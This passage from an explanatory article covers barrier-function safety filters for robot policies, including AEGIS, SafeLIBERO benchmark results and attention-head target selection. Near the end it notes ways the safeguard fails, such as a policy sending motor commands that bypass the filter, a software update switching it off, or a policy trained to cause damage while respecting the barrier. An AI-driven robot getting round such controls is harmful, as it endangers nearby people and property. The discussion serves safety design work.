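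Controllers that accumulate their past errors are especially vulnerable. Suppose such a controller has a reference speed of 3 m/s, and the filter holds the cart at 1 m/s for 5 seconds. The controller accumulates 10 m of error and may keep commanding extra speed long after the obstacle has gone. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore filter the controller's reference instead, as a governor does. Their method needs a model of the controller, so replacing the controller would require a new filter design.

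Learned policies have a similar problem, because the filter can push the robot into states that were not in the training data. Vamsi and colleagues anticipated this when they trained a policy to imitate an expert driver. They disturbed some of the expert's actions so that the data also included states the expert would normally avoid.

### Barrier filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, but a barrier function needs positions and shapes. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a system that obtains these from camera data. Before the robot moves, AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model to identify, from the instruction and the scene, the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS encloses the points in the smallest possible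 ellipsoid and represents the robot's gripper with another. The barrier function is the distance from the obstacle to a plane that separates it from the gripper, and a quadratic program corrects the gripper motion that the policy outputs.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not touch the obstacle if both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and measured all of it, which the software does not ensure. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, and some of these may belong to the obstacle.

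Hu and colleagues' benchmark, SafeLIBERO, adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has two obstacle placements, and each placement is run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The control loop runs 20 times a second. They report that AEGIS improved collision avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10% over baseline policies without a filter. They also tested the system on a real robot.

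In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added moving obstacles to the benchmark. Each obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds, more slowly than the arm, then stops. They ran the policy π0.5 without a filter and with each of two barrier filters. One filter, a stand-in for systems such as AEGIS, received the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it. The other tracked every object with cameras at each control step. The table averages their results over the benchmark's four task groups.

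| Obstacle | Filter | Collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | none | 88% | 55% | 12% |
| | position fixed at start | 18% | 73% | 63% |
| | positions updated | 24% | 68% | 60% |
| Still, in the path | none | 77% | 58% | 20% |
| | position fixed at start | 24% | 68% | 56% |
| | positions updated | 31% | 71% | 54% |
| Moving | none | 76% | 69% | 21% |
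| | position fixed at start | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| | positions updated | 27% | 69% | 56% |

With still obstacles, both filters made the robot safer and more successful. One likely reason is that a collision can knock the target away or block the arm. However, in the long-task group, the filter with updated positions reduced task completion for all three kinds of obstacle, for example from 47% to 35% with obstacles in the path.

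When obstacles moved, the filter that used a fixed obstacle position was almost useless, because it kept the gripper away from a place the obstacle had left. In such a run, the robot can collide even if the barrier condition holds at every step.

Even with a still obstacle and its true starting position, the robot collided in 18 to 24% of runs. Park and colleagues' barriers protect only the gripper, but their collision count includes contact between an obstacle and any part of the robot, so some of these collisions may involve the rest of the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter protects the whole arm, and fewer than 9% of runs in their own benchmark had a collision.

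Updating the objects' positions takes longer than solving the quadratic program. Park and colleagues' complete filter needed 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available. Finding the objects in the image took 19 milliseconds, calculating their positions took 9, and solving the quadratic program took 11.

### When the filter takes information from the policy

A robot has to touch the object it is meant to pick up, so the filter must not treat that object as an obstacle. AEGIS uses a separate model to choose the obstacle. Park and colleagues identify the target from the policy's own attention heads, the parts of the neural network that weight different regions of the image. They found one head that reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle, or every object if none stands out clearly enough. Reading the attention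 head takes less than a millisecond.

This shortcut makes the filter's list of obstacles depend on the policy, although the barrier condition still holds for the listed obstacles under any nominal command. Park and colleagues selected the attention head by observing π0.5 in four runs. They describe the method as applicable to any policy of this type, but a different or retrained policy may need a different head. If the head no longer follows the target after retraining, the filter may leave the wrong object off the list and allow the gripper to hit it.

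A designer can avoid this by taking the target from outside the policy, for example from the operator's instruction. The filter then depends on a separate model to interpret the instruction, and Park and colleagues consider such models too slow to run at every control step.

### Changes that invalidate the proof

Changing the robot can also invalidate the proof, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the acceleration-commanded cart weighs 100 kg and its owner adds a 50 kg load. The same braking force then slows it at 1.33 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². As on a wet floor, a cart on the edge of the safe set at 5 m/s can no longer stop in time, and it hits the wall at 2.9 m/s. A longer gripper causes a similar problem on an arm, because part of it extends beyond the shape the filter protects.

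If the policy can also send commands to the motors by a route that bypasses the filter, or if a software update can switch the filter off, the safety proof no longer applies to the commands the motors receive. A manufacturer that lets owners customise the policy therefore has to keep the filter, its model and its sensors separate from the parts owners can change.

Even with all these parts intact, the filter covers only the hazards written into h. The barrier function in AEGIS keeps the gripper away from one obstacle, but it doesn't limit how hard the gripper squeezes a glass or prevent the robot from pouring water over a laptop without touching it. A policy trained to cause such damage could do so without ever violating the barrier condition.

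Other safeguards address hazards that are hard to express as distances. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts AEGIS with RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate safety rules written in ordinary language into formal logic. The survey places RoboGuard in the slow reasoning loop, whereas a barrier filter works in the fast one. The two methods can complement each other, but RoboGuard is unreliable when its language model misunderstands a rule, just as a barrier filter is when the cameras miss an obstacle.

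### Filtering during training

Designers can also use a filter while training a policy and remove the filter afterward. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a humanoid robot learned to climb stairs by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). During training, a barrier filter corrected the policy's actions, and an extra reward encouraged safe ones. The trained policy climbed stairs without the filter.

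The paper supports this approach by arguing that a policy always trained behind a filter may never learn to respect the limits itself. A strict filter can also prevent the robot from discovering efficient movements. However, safety then depends on what the network has learned. Further training could change this behaviour, and no theorem would show whether the new policy is still safe. A robot whose owner may retrain it would therefore also need the filter during operation.
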